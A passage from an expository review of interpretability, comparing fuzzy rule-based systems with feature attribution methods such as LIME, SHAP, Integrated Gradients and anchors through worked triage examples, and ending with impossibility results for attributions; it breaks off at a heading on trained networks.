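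How much this requires depends on which relations are on the list. Bodenhofer and Bauer note that if the list has only order and inclusion, "small", "medium" and "large" could all have the same fuzzy set without breaking any relation. They then add others, for example that nothing is both small and at least medium, and that "small or medium" means the same as "at most medium". For sets that reach 1 somewhere, they prove that all the relations on the full list hold exactly when the sets are in the right order, no set falls and then rises again, and the memberships add up to 1 at every value.

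Under the theorem's conditions, three trapezoid-shaped sets can be described with four numbers instead of the twelve needed when they are placed independently, so a learning algorithm has less to search. The theorem also allows software to replace "small or medium" with "at most medium" anywhere in a rule base without checking the numbers. However, the proof uses a particular fuzzy version of "and", under which a temperature of 38 °C is "fever and normal" to degree 0. Under the multiplication used in Model 2, the degree is 0.25.

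Model 2's temperature sets meet all three conditions before and after the half-degree shift. They would still meet them if membership in "fever" rose between 30 and 32 °C. The conditions only restrict how the sets relate to one another, so someone who knows about fevers has to decide which temperatures each word covers.

A relative measure can then check how far training moves the sets from where the expert put them. Galende and colleagues extend one such measure, GM3M, which is the cube root of the product of three scores. The scores measure how far a set's peak has moved, how much its shape has changed and how much of its area still overlaps the original. If training is allowed to move a triangular set's peak by at most one degree and moves it by half a degree, the first score is 0.5. The measure depends on the quality of the reference sets, which in some studies are evenly spaced defaults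 that no expert has looked at.

### Training for distinguishability

ANFIS, a method from 1993, adjusts fuzzy sets the way a neural network adjusts its weights, in repeated small steps that reduce the error. Nothing stops it from making two sets overlap almost completely. In *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) developed X-ANFIS, a variant that separates such sets again during training.

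Each round has three steps. The system first computes the firing strengths and fits the rules' conclusions to the data. It then shifts the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets to reduce the error. In the last step it ignores the error and moves the centres of neighbouring sets towards a target distance, leaving the widths alone. With c for a set's centre and σ for its width, the distance is

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

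on features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The target was between 0.4 and 0.5.

Khaled and colleagues tested the method on nine public data sets, with five rules per model in the main comparison. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

| Data | R², ANFIS | R², X-ANFIS | D, ANFIS | D, X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
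| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals, daily | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals, hourly | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Steel industry energy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

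X-ANFIS did worse than ANFIS by 0.01 or 0.02 on six data sets and by 0.13 on airfoil noise. It matched ANFIS on energy efficiency and beat it on daily bike rentals. The two methods also use differently shaped membership functions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the third step.

Of the 5,032 models the study trained, only ten are X-ANFIS models, while 5,000 belong to a rival method that adds accuracy and distinguishability into one score and tries 500 weightings. The rival method did much worse. On the power plant data, it reached a D above 0.25 only when R² fell below 0.8.

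A D of 0.50 may not make the sets easy to tell apart, because the formula contains the difference between the two widths but not the widths themselves. If "low" and "high" have centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and equal widths, D is 0.5. With the membership function that X-ANFIS uses and a width of 0.1, a value at the centre of "low" belongs to "high" to degree 0.04, as a reader would expect, but a width of 1 raises that degree to 0.8.

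The fuzzy sets also have limited space. A model with five rules has five sets per feature, and if all five centres lie between 0 and 1, as the study intends, neighbouring centres are at most 0.25 apart on average. The rest of the distance between sets has to come from differences in width, so some neighbours differ mainly in how broad they are. That difference is hard to express with words like "low" and "medium". Khaled and colleagues had a similar problem with 50 rules, where they had to give up either coverage or meaningful sets.

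### What should number seven plus or minus two?

Papers on fuzzy systems often justify a size limit with the figure 7±2, which comes from psychological research on short-term memory capacity. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) uses it in a study of images from inside the digestive tract. A neural network divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The method groups these descriptions around typical examples of normal and abnormal tissue and builds rules about how similar a patch is to each example, such as "IF similarity to this abnormal example is high AND similarity to that normal example is low, THEN abnormal".

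One set of images produced 35 rules, none with more than six conditions. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis conclude that the whole rule base is within the 7±2 bound. But they introduce the bound as a limit on the number of conditions in one rule, which each of the 35 rules meets. The rule base as a whole exceeds 7±2, since it has 35 rules and might have up to 210 conditions. A single rule also doesn't determine the result for an image, because the system labels an image abnormal when at least half of its 196 patches are classified as abnormal.

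In their desalination study, Khaled and colleagues instead cite the figure as a limit on the number of input features, alongside a recommendation of at most three conditions per rule and a warning against going above seven. A memory limit may not apply to any of these, since people reading rules on paper can look back at them. A test with readers would be better evidence, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis plan one with clinicians. Their method helps clinicians in one respect, because it can display every tissue example as a real image patch.

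### Hüllermeier's "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier (2017) argues in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* that fuzzy systems became known as interpretable when experts wrote them by hand. Those systems were small and close to what the expert already had in mind. When an algorithm learns the system from data, the expert is using a model they did not write, and Hüllermeier thinks such a model is no more interpretable than other kinds of model and often less so.

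His most specific complaint is that words such as "high" may not describe the fuzzy sets they label. A learning algorithm places the sets where they improve predictions, and a few outliers in the data can move them. The resulting sets may not match any word, and two users may choose different words for the same set. Showing users the curves that define the sets instead would overwhelm them with technical detail.

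He also objects that the rules interact. In a crisp rule list one rule decides each case, but all three rules of Model 2 contribute to the urgency of 0.64, which is not the conclusion of any of them. This can mislead readers, as in one of Hüllermeier's own examples, a set of eight rules that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester. One rule gives a high colour yield for medium temperature and a high dye concentration. Another gives a medium yield for the same conditions when the dyeing time is low. A reader would take the second rule for an exception that overrides the first, but it never fires more strongly than the first, because adding a condition cannot raise a rule's firing strength. In a weighted average, the second rule could pull the result at most halfway from "high" to "medium".

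Mendel and Bonissone (2021), in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, go further and argue that if-then rules are not a valid explanation of a fuzzy system's output. They would say only that the conditions of a small subset of the rules are symptomatic of the output. For the patient in Model 2, that means reporting that fever, age and low oxygen go with an urgency of 0.64, without claiming that any rule implies it. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2018) similarly argue that Mamdani systems can give very different results from those obtained by reading the rules as logical implications.

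The interaction between rules can be measured to some extent. In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) study fuzzy classifiers in which the rule with the highest firing strength decides. They translate such a classifier into crisp rules with exactly the same outputs and count those. Their example has three fuzzy rules with one condition each. These divide the inputs into four regions, two of which contain a pair of competing rules, so the translation needs six crisp rules. In the worst case, N fuzzy rules become N × 2^(N−1) crisp ones, which is 12 for three rules and 5,120 for ten. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues expect real systems to stay far below this, but two systems with almost the same number of fuzzy rules can still differ greatly in the number of crisp ones. The crisp rules are not always simple either, because where fuzzy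 rules compete, the translation contains conditions such as "this rule's firing strength is at least as high as the other's", which can't be checked without the membership functions.

Hüllermeier's remaining objection is that the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of d inputs has p fuzzy sets and the system has a rule for every combination, it has p^d rules, as *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* also notes. Three sets per input give 27 rules for three inputs and 59,049 for ten. Many learning algorithms skip combinations that are unnecessary for the data, but Hüllermeier expects almost exponential growth even then, because each rule covers only a small part of the input space.

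X-ANFIS modelled superconductivity with 81 features and five rules, but it kept the number of rules down by making them very long. Every rule has a condition for every feature, so the five rules contain 405 conditions, each with its own fuzzy set. Khaled and colleagues nevertheless say that the number of features posed no problem for interpretability.

### Constrained sets, hierarchies and small trees

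Many fuzzy researchers accept part of this criticism. *Paving the way to explainable Artificial Intelligence with fuzzy modeling* (2021) says that fuzzy models are not understandable by default and need careful design. In one such design, the fuzzy sets are chosen before training and stay fixed.

Khaled and colleagues built a fuzzy system with fixed sets for a desalination process in which water passes through a membrane. They used formulas from membrane science to combine several measurements and split the data by membrane type and orientation, which left three inputs. Each input had three evenly spaced sets for "low", "medium" and "high". Of the 27 possible rules, they removed those that hardly ever fired and kept 15. Training changed only the rules' conclusions. The average error was 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for a system whose sets came from clustering the data. Each figure is the best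 of 100 runs. In absolute terms the errors were practically equal (0.486 and 0.49 litres per square metre per hour), so the fixed sets did not reduce accuracy here.

The study also presents its 15 rules as a structural advantage over the 18 rules of the clustered system. But at the precision printed, those 18 rules include only four different ones, which appear eight times, six times, three times and once. Since repeating a rule in a weighted average gives it more weight, a reader could replace the list with four weighted rules. The system with fixed sets has 15 distinct rules, and because of the split, it would take four such rule bases to cover every membrane configuration. The advantage of the fixed sets is that a plant engineer can read "low pressure difference" and know what range that means.

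A hierarchy of small fuzzy systems slows the growth in the number of rules as inputs are added. If a function f(x, y, z) can be written as g(x, h(y, z)), one system can compute h and another can compute g. With three sets per variable, that takes 9 + 9 = 18 rules instead of 27. For ten inputs, a chain of nine such systems needs 81 rules instead of 59,049. But rules in the later systems refer to the outputs of earlier ones, and a learned combination of age and blood pressure, for example, may not correspond to anything a doctor has a name for. Hüllermeier warns that hierarchies may reduce interpretability further in exchange for having fewer rules, and notes that few people use them in practice. He prefers fuzzy pattern trees, which combine inputs step by step with simple operations such as a fuzzy "and" or an average.

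In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) keep the rule base small by growing it one condition at a time, like a decision tree, and stopping when another condition would help too little. They compared the method with others on ten data sets. In the table, CART and C4.5 are standard decision-tree methods, and RIPPER is the crisp rule learner from the previous section.

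| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 76.9% | 10.4 | 23.7 |
| Fuzzy rules found by simulated evolution | 76.9% | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| RIPPER | 76.9% | 16.0 | 31.4 |
| CART | 81.8% | 39.8 | 228.6 |
| C4.5 | 83.6% | 131.9 | 1,068.6 |

The fuzzy tree is about a tenth the size of CART's trees and 4.9 percentage points less accurate. Its size advantage over RIPPER is much smaller, and RIPPER's crisp conditions need no membership functions.

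In a second version, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the fuzzy sets before it grows the tree. It stores each corner of the sets as an increase over the previous one, so "low", "medium" and "high" always stay in order and cover the whole range. This guarantee is weaker than Bodenhofer and Bauer's because the memberships need not add up to 1. Average accuracy rose to 79.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from Ring, an artificial data set where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 83.7%. The vocabulary for Ring was the same three words in both versions, but the words covered different ranges.

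## How do attribution methods explain one output of a neural network?

People can at least read a rule base, whether crisp or fuzzy. A trained neural network has only its weights, so many researchers explain its outputs one at a time, by dividing each output among the input features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these attributions relative to a baseline, an input chosen for comparison.

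Under this approach, a model is interpretable if someone can explain each of its outputs. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, formalise this as "instance-wise interpretability". They imagine people rating every possible explanation of one output from 0 to 1, and count an explanation as valid if its rating is close enough to 1. This definition does not depend on the model's size. Some attribution researchers use the word more strictly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use "interpretability" only for what a person can predict, audit or modify from a model's structure alone, and treat attribution as a separate problem.

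Model 1 admits patients with low oxygen and patients over 65 who have a fever. Suppose the hospital hides the model's code, so an analyst can only submit patient data and see the output, 1 for admit or 0 for discharge.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one input. It has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
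2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random selections of the parts.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear formula that uses at most K parts and has the smallest weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Take a patient with a fever, who is over 65 and has low oxygen. There are only eight copies, so the analyst can try them all. If the weight halves with every condition switched off, the best formula is

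0.15 + 0.22 × fever + 0.22 × over 65 + 0.56 × low oxygen

With K = 1, LIME would report only low oxygen. The formula gives this patient 1.15 instead of the model's output of 1, because a straight-line formula can't reproduce a rule that needs two conditions together. The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. If all eight copies count equally, the coefficients become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that σ is hard to set, especially with many features.

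LIME can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the training data, where 22% of posts contained "Posting" and 99% of those were about atheism.

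The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME can't explain that label by switching patches of the image on and off.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They then asked which explanations of this form have three properties:

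- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

Only one does. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of feature i is

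φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and all the others have baseline values. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP.

The formula is equivalent to changing the features one at a time from the baseline patient's values to the real patient's, crediting each feature with the resulting change in output, and averaging its credit over all possible orders. For Model 1, the baseline is a patient for whom no condition holds, so the output is 0. The table shows which feature turns the output to 1 in each of the six orders.

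| Order | Patient with all three conditions | Patient with fever and over 65 only |
|---|---|---|
| fever, age, oxygen | age | age |
| age, fever, oxygen | fever | fever |
| fever, oxygen, age | oxygen | age |
| age, oxygen, fever | oxygen | fever |
| oxygen, fever, age | oxygen | age |
| oxygen, age, fever | oxygen | fever |

For the first patient, fever and age each get the credit once and oxygen gets it four times, so the attributions are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. For the second patient, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The formula gives the same results. For oxygen in the first patient, the four possible groups S have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding oxygen changes the output for every group except the last, which already contains fever and age, so the sum is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

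In both cases the attributions add up to 1, the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. LIME's attributions don't necessarily have it.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values with different weights. The formula must match the model exactly when every feature is on and when every feature is off, and each copy in between gets a weight that depends on how many of its features are on. For Model 1, the six copies in between each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit again gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. This method, Kernel SHAP, can use a sample of the copies when there are too many to try.

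### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the features in one forward and backward pass through a network, so using them as attributions takes little computation. But a feature that matters can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

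Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example where the function is flat at the input, x gets an attribution of 1. The attributions always satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

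The method needs usable gradients, which a rule or a sharp threshold doesn't have. But a single unit with weights 1, 1 and 2 reproduces Model 1, and a steep smooth curve could replace its threshold. For the patient with all three conditions, each feature's gradient is then proportional to its weight at every point on the line, so the attributions are about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

The unit with weights 0.83, 0.91 and 1.70 gets attributions of about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.49 instead, even though its output matches the other unit's for all eight kinds of patient. The units differ only on inputs that no patient can have, such as half a fever, and Integrated Gradients passes through those inputs.

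### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a form of explanation that lies between attributions and rules. An anchor is a rule that applies to the input and almost guarantees its output, whatever values the other features take. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The table gives some candidate anchors for the patient with all three conditions, assuming that the eight kinds of patient are equally common.

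| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Over 65 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Fever and over 65 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Low oxygen | 1 | 1/2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and choose the rule with the greatest coverage among those that pass. Here that rule is "low oxygen". For the patient with normal oxygen, the anchor is "fever and over 65". These anchors match the two rules in the hidden code, but if the required precision were only 0.7, "fever" would also pass and would replace "fever and over 65" because it has greater coverage.

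Many features produce too many possible rules to check, so the algorithm builds rules one condition at a time. It keeps the ten best candidates and queries the model until it has enough evidence about their precision.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data about income, rearrest and loans, with three types of model for each. On new cases that satisfied an anchor, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 1.1%, for a neural network that predicted rearrest, to 28.6%.

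Anchors become long when an input is close to the boundary between two outputs. The income model gave one person a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that output had nine conditions. Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same new case, just as two rules in a rule set can clash. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest requiring higher precision if it happens.

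### How researchers score these explanations

Shahrzad and colleagues list fidelity, stability, comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the criteria for explanations of black-box models. Sarpong and Commey give measurable versions of each:

- Fidelity: how well the attributions predict the change in output when someone alters the features.
- Stability: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
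- Comprehensiveness: how far the output falls when someone removes the top-ranked features. A large fall is good.
- Sufficiency: how far the output falls when only the top-ranked features remain. A small fall is good.

Correct attributions can still get bad scores. For the patient with all three conditions, the top feature is low oxygen. Removing it leaves the output at 1 because fever and age are enough for admission, so comprehensiveness is the worst possible. Keeping only low oxygen also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is perfect. For the patient with only fever and age, the scores are reversed because removing fever changes the output to 0, and so does keeping only fever.

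Fidelity scores depend on which changes the tester makes. One common score, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the actual change, so lower is better. Suppose the tester removes one condition at a time from the patient with all three. The output never changes, so an explanation that gives every feature 0 gets a perfect score of 0, while the Shapley values get 0.17. If the tester removes two conditions at a time, the Shapley values get 0.06 and the all-zero explanation gets 0.67.

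Other tests change the model. In one, researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers and check whether the attributions change. Sarpong and Commey report that two gradient-based methods for images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test, so their pictures showed little of what the network had learned. Another test, ROAR, removes the features a method ranks highest and retrains the model to see how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better on ROAR than a random ranking. Sarpong and Commey add that the scores often rank methods differently, so the best method on one may be the worst on another.

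None of these criteria measures the size of the model. A network with millions of weights could return the same outputs as Model 1 and get the same scores for the same attributions. Subhash and colleagues include compactness among the properties of a good explanation, but a compact attribution is just a short list of numbers, and the list can have three numbers for a model of any size. They also include homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

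### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can change every number in an explanation. The table gives the Shapley values for the patient with all three conditions under four baselines.

| Baseline | Fever | Over 65 | Low oxygen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition holds | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Low oxygen only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all eight kinds | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 3/8 |

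Every row is correct, but each answers a different question. The second row explains why the hospital admitted this patient and not one with only a fever. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers don't report the baseline or present the result as the only possible one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because the baseline specifies the question.

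Images rarely have an obvious baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with three baselines, using the DiffID score, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a blank image, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. A new version that replaces the straight line with a different path scored between 0.31 and 0.35. The quality of its explanations depends less on the baseline, but the attributions themselves may still differ from one baseline to another.

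The choice of baseline matters less in some tasks. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that changing the baseline had little effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for short texts.

Another fix is to average attributions over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that one such method, Expected Gradients, improves stability in practice. The method draws its baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data, which the analyst must still choose. For the patient with a fever who is over 65 and has normal oxygen, averaging over the eight kinds of patient changes oxygen's attribution from 0 to −5/24, since the normal reading now counts against admission. Averaging the baselines themselves into one input is riskier, because that input may be a state that never occurs.

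### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, described it as fairly robust to this noise because distant samples get low weights. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later identified sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME, and *Green LIME* (2025) called instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

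SHAP has the same weakness. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a model confidently predicted against a credit applicant, and rerunning the same procedure on that prediction produced lists of the three most important features with no feature in common. A newer sampling method made the sizes of the attributions vary less, but the rankings remained about as unstable as with random sampling.

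It is better to measure the variation between runs than to hide it by fixing the random seed, which makes every run identical. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME several times on the same image and averages the rank correlation between each pair of runs. The average is 1 if the ranking never changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much the attributions vary between seeds and uses this as a noise floor for its other comparisons.

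Running an explainer several times multiplies the computation, though not always by much. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measured whether features remain distinguishable from one run to the next, and found that its estimates depended little on the number of runs. With five runs, however, the features of one data set looked more distinct than they were. *Green LIME* is meant to avoid repetition by choosing the altered copies of the input with methods from experimental design, because many random copies give no information about the model's behaviour near the input.

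### Disagreement between methods

Different methods give different attributions even without sampling noise. The results below are for the patient with all three conditions, compared with a baseline where none holds.

| Method | Fever | Over 65 | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weight halving with each condition removed | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients, smooth unit with weights 1, 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

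All three methods rank oxygen first here, but on real models the rankings often differ too. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, according to Sarpong and Commey. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, who said such disagreement was common in their work (*XALIGN*, 2026). Practitioners can't reliably resolve it, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). That paper also compares different models that make the same predictions, and attributes the remaining disagreement to the type of model.

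Attribution methods sometimes disagree, and no fact settles which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. For the inputs 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the 1, because only that input limits the output. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

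Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking whether the methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and finally estimating their sampling errors. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. Both approaches can help an analyst understand a conflict, but someone still has to choose which explanation to give a patient.

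### Cost

Exact Shapley values may require the model's output for every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree-based models in time that depends on the number and size of the trees instead. For other models, the values are usually estimated by sampling, which brings back the instability because the estimates can vary between runs.

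Integrated Gradients needs much less computation, with 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, on 2016 hardware, took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 altered copies of the input, and about 10 minutes for an image network. Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### Inputs that could not occur

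The altered copies may be unlike anything in the training data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* points out that Kernel SHAP combines values from the input with values from other cases, and that LIME changes each feature independently of the others. If the features include age and years of employment, a copy may describe a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The model had no such cases to learn from, but its output for them still affects the explanation.

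Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this in LIME and Kernel SHAP. The attacker builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanations don't show the discrimination.

Attribution methods can avoid this problem by using only realistic inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, averaging the model's output over the values that absent features would plausibly have given the known ones, but Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent to make the calculation feasible. Other researchers estimate the realistic values with a statistical or generative model, but then someone has to check that model too.

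Using only realistic inputs can also give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a model admits a patient if and only if they are over 65. Half of all patients are over 65, and all of them, and no one else, hold a senior bus pass, which the model doesn't use. If the calculation varies age and pass independently, a 70-year-old's age gets an attribution of 1/2 and the pass gets 0, but the calculation includes 70-year-olds without passes, who don't exist. If it uses only realistic patients, the pass predicts admission as well as age does, so each gets 1/4. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race directly needs the first calculation, even though some of its inputs are impossible.

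## Why do explanations of single outputs not describe the whole model?

An attribution method can return the same explanation for two models that treat other patients in opposite ways. Model 1 admits patients who have a fever and are over 65, as well as anyone with low oxygen. Model 3 is another invented classifier that uses the same three features:

- IF fever AND over 65 AND normal oxygen, THEN admit.
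- OTHERWISE discharge.

Models 1 and 3 both admit a 70-year-old with a fever and normal oxygen. If the baseline is a patient with none of the three findings, the Shapley values for fever, age and low oxygen are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in both models. But Model 1 admits a patient whose only finding is low oxygen, and Model 3 sends that patient home. The models give different outputs for every patient with low oxygen, which is four of the eight possible combinations of findings.

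The Shapley values don't show this because the calculation only combines values from the patient and the baseline. Both have normal oxygen, so it never uses either model's output for a patient with low oxygen. A reader can tell the models apart by reading their rules, but not by counting conditions, since each model has three.

### How much one explanation rules out

There are 256 ways to assign "admit" or "discharge" to eight kinds of patient, and 128 of them admit this patient. The Shapley values narrow these down to 32 by showing that the baseline patient goes home and that fever alone leads to the same output as age alone. They don't show what that output is, so a model that admits anyone who has a fever or is over 65 could also get 1/2, 1/2 and 0. They also don't constrain the output for any of the four kinds of low-oxygen patient.

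A different baseline can separate Models 1 and 3, but it makes some other pairs of models look the same. If the baseline is the average over all eight kinds of patient, fever and age get 7/24 each in both models, while the oxygen reading gets −5/24 in Model 1 and 7/24 in Model 3. Now suppose one hospital admits patients who meet at least two of the conditions "fever", "over 65" and "normal oxygen", and a second admits those who meet exactly one or all three. For the same 70-year-old, every feature gets 1/6 at both hospitals. But if any one of the three features changed, the first hospital would still admit the patient and the second would not. The second hospital's policy makes no medical sense, but the attributions don't rule it out.

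Anchors, the rules that almost guarantee an output, do distinguish Model 1 from Model 3. The rule "fever and over 65" has a precision of 1 in Model 1 and only 1/2 in Model 3. But its precision would still be 1 if someone deleted the low-oxygen rule from Model 1, so this anchor can't show whether the model contains that rule.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist whenever the possible models are varied enough. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

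Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which varies features independently. LIME and plain gradients don't, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The set of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The yes/no triage models illustrate the problem but are not instances of the theorem, because their features are not continuous.

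Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number as the feature's attribution, some possible model has both, and the proof constructs one. Suppose a risk score depends only on temperature, the patient's temperature is 38 °C and the baseline patient's is 36.5 °C. By completeness, the attribution for temperature is the score at 38 °C minus the score at 36.5 °C. The user wants to know how the score behaves between 37.5 and 38.5 °C. The table gives points for four possible models, and straight lines join each model's points.

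| Model | 36.5 °C (baseline) | 37.5 °C | 38 °C (patient) | 38.5 °C | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Near the patient, the risk rises with temperature in A and C and falls in B and D. The attribution depends only on the line's value at 36.5 °C, which the designer of the example can choose freely. For a baseline of many patients, the designer can use the same construction and adjust the slope of the outer line until the average output has the required value.

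Two common readings of attributions are therefore unsafe. A positive attribution does not mean that raising the feature raises the output (D), and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect (A and B). Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results.

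The theorem also limits more sophisticated ways of using the attribution. Suppose an analyst sees only the attribution and must say whether the risk rises or falls. Let *a* be the probability of a correct answer that the analyst can guarantee for all rising models, and *b* the same for all falling models. Then *a* + *b* is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

Making the neighbourhood smaller doesn't help, because the attribution still depends on the baseline, which may be far away. A gradient does help in this case, because it is +0.2 per degree at 38 °C in A and C, and −0.2 in B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods can fail on the same task, so a method with more of the desirable mathematical properties can be worse at answering a user's question.

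### Trained networks

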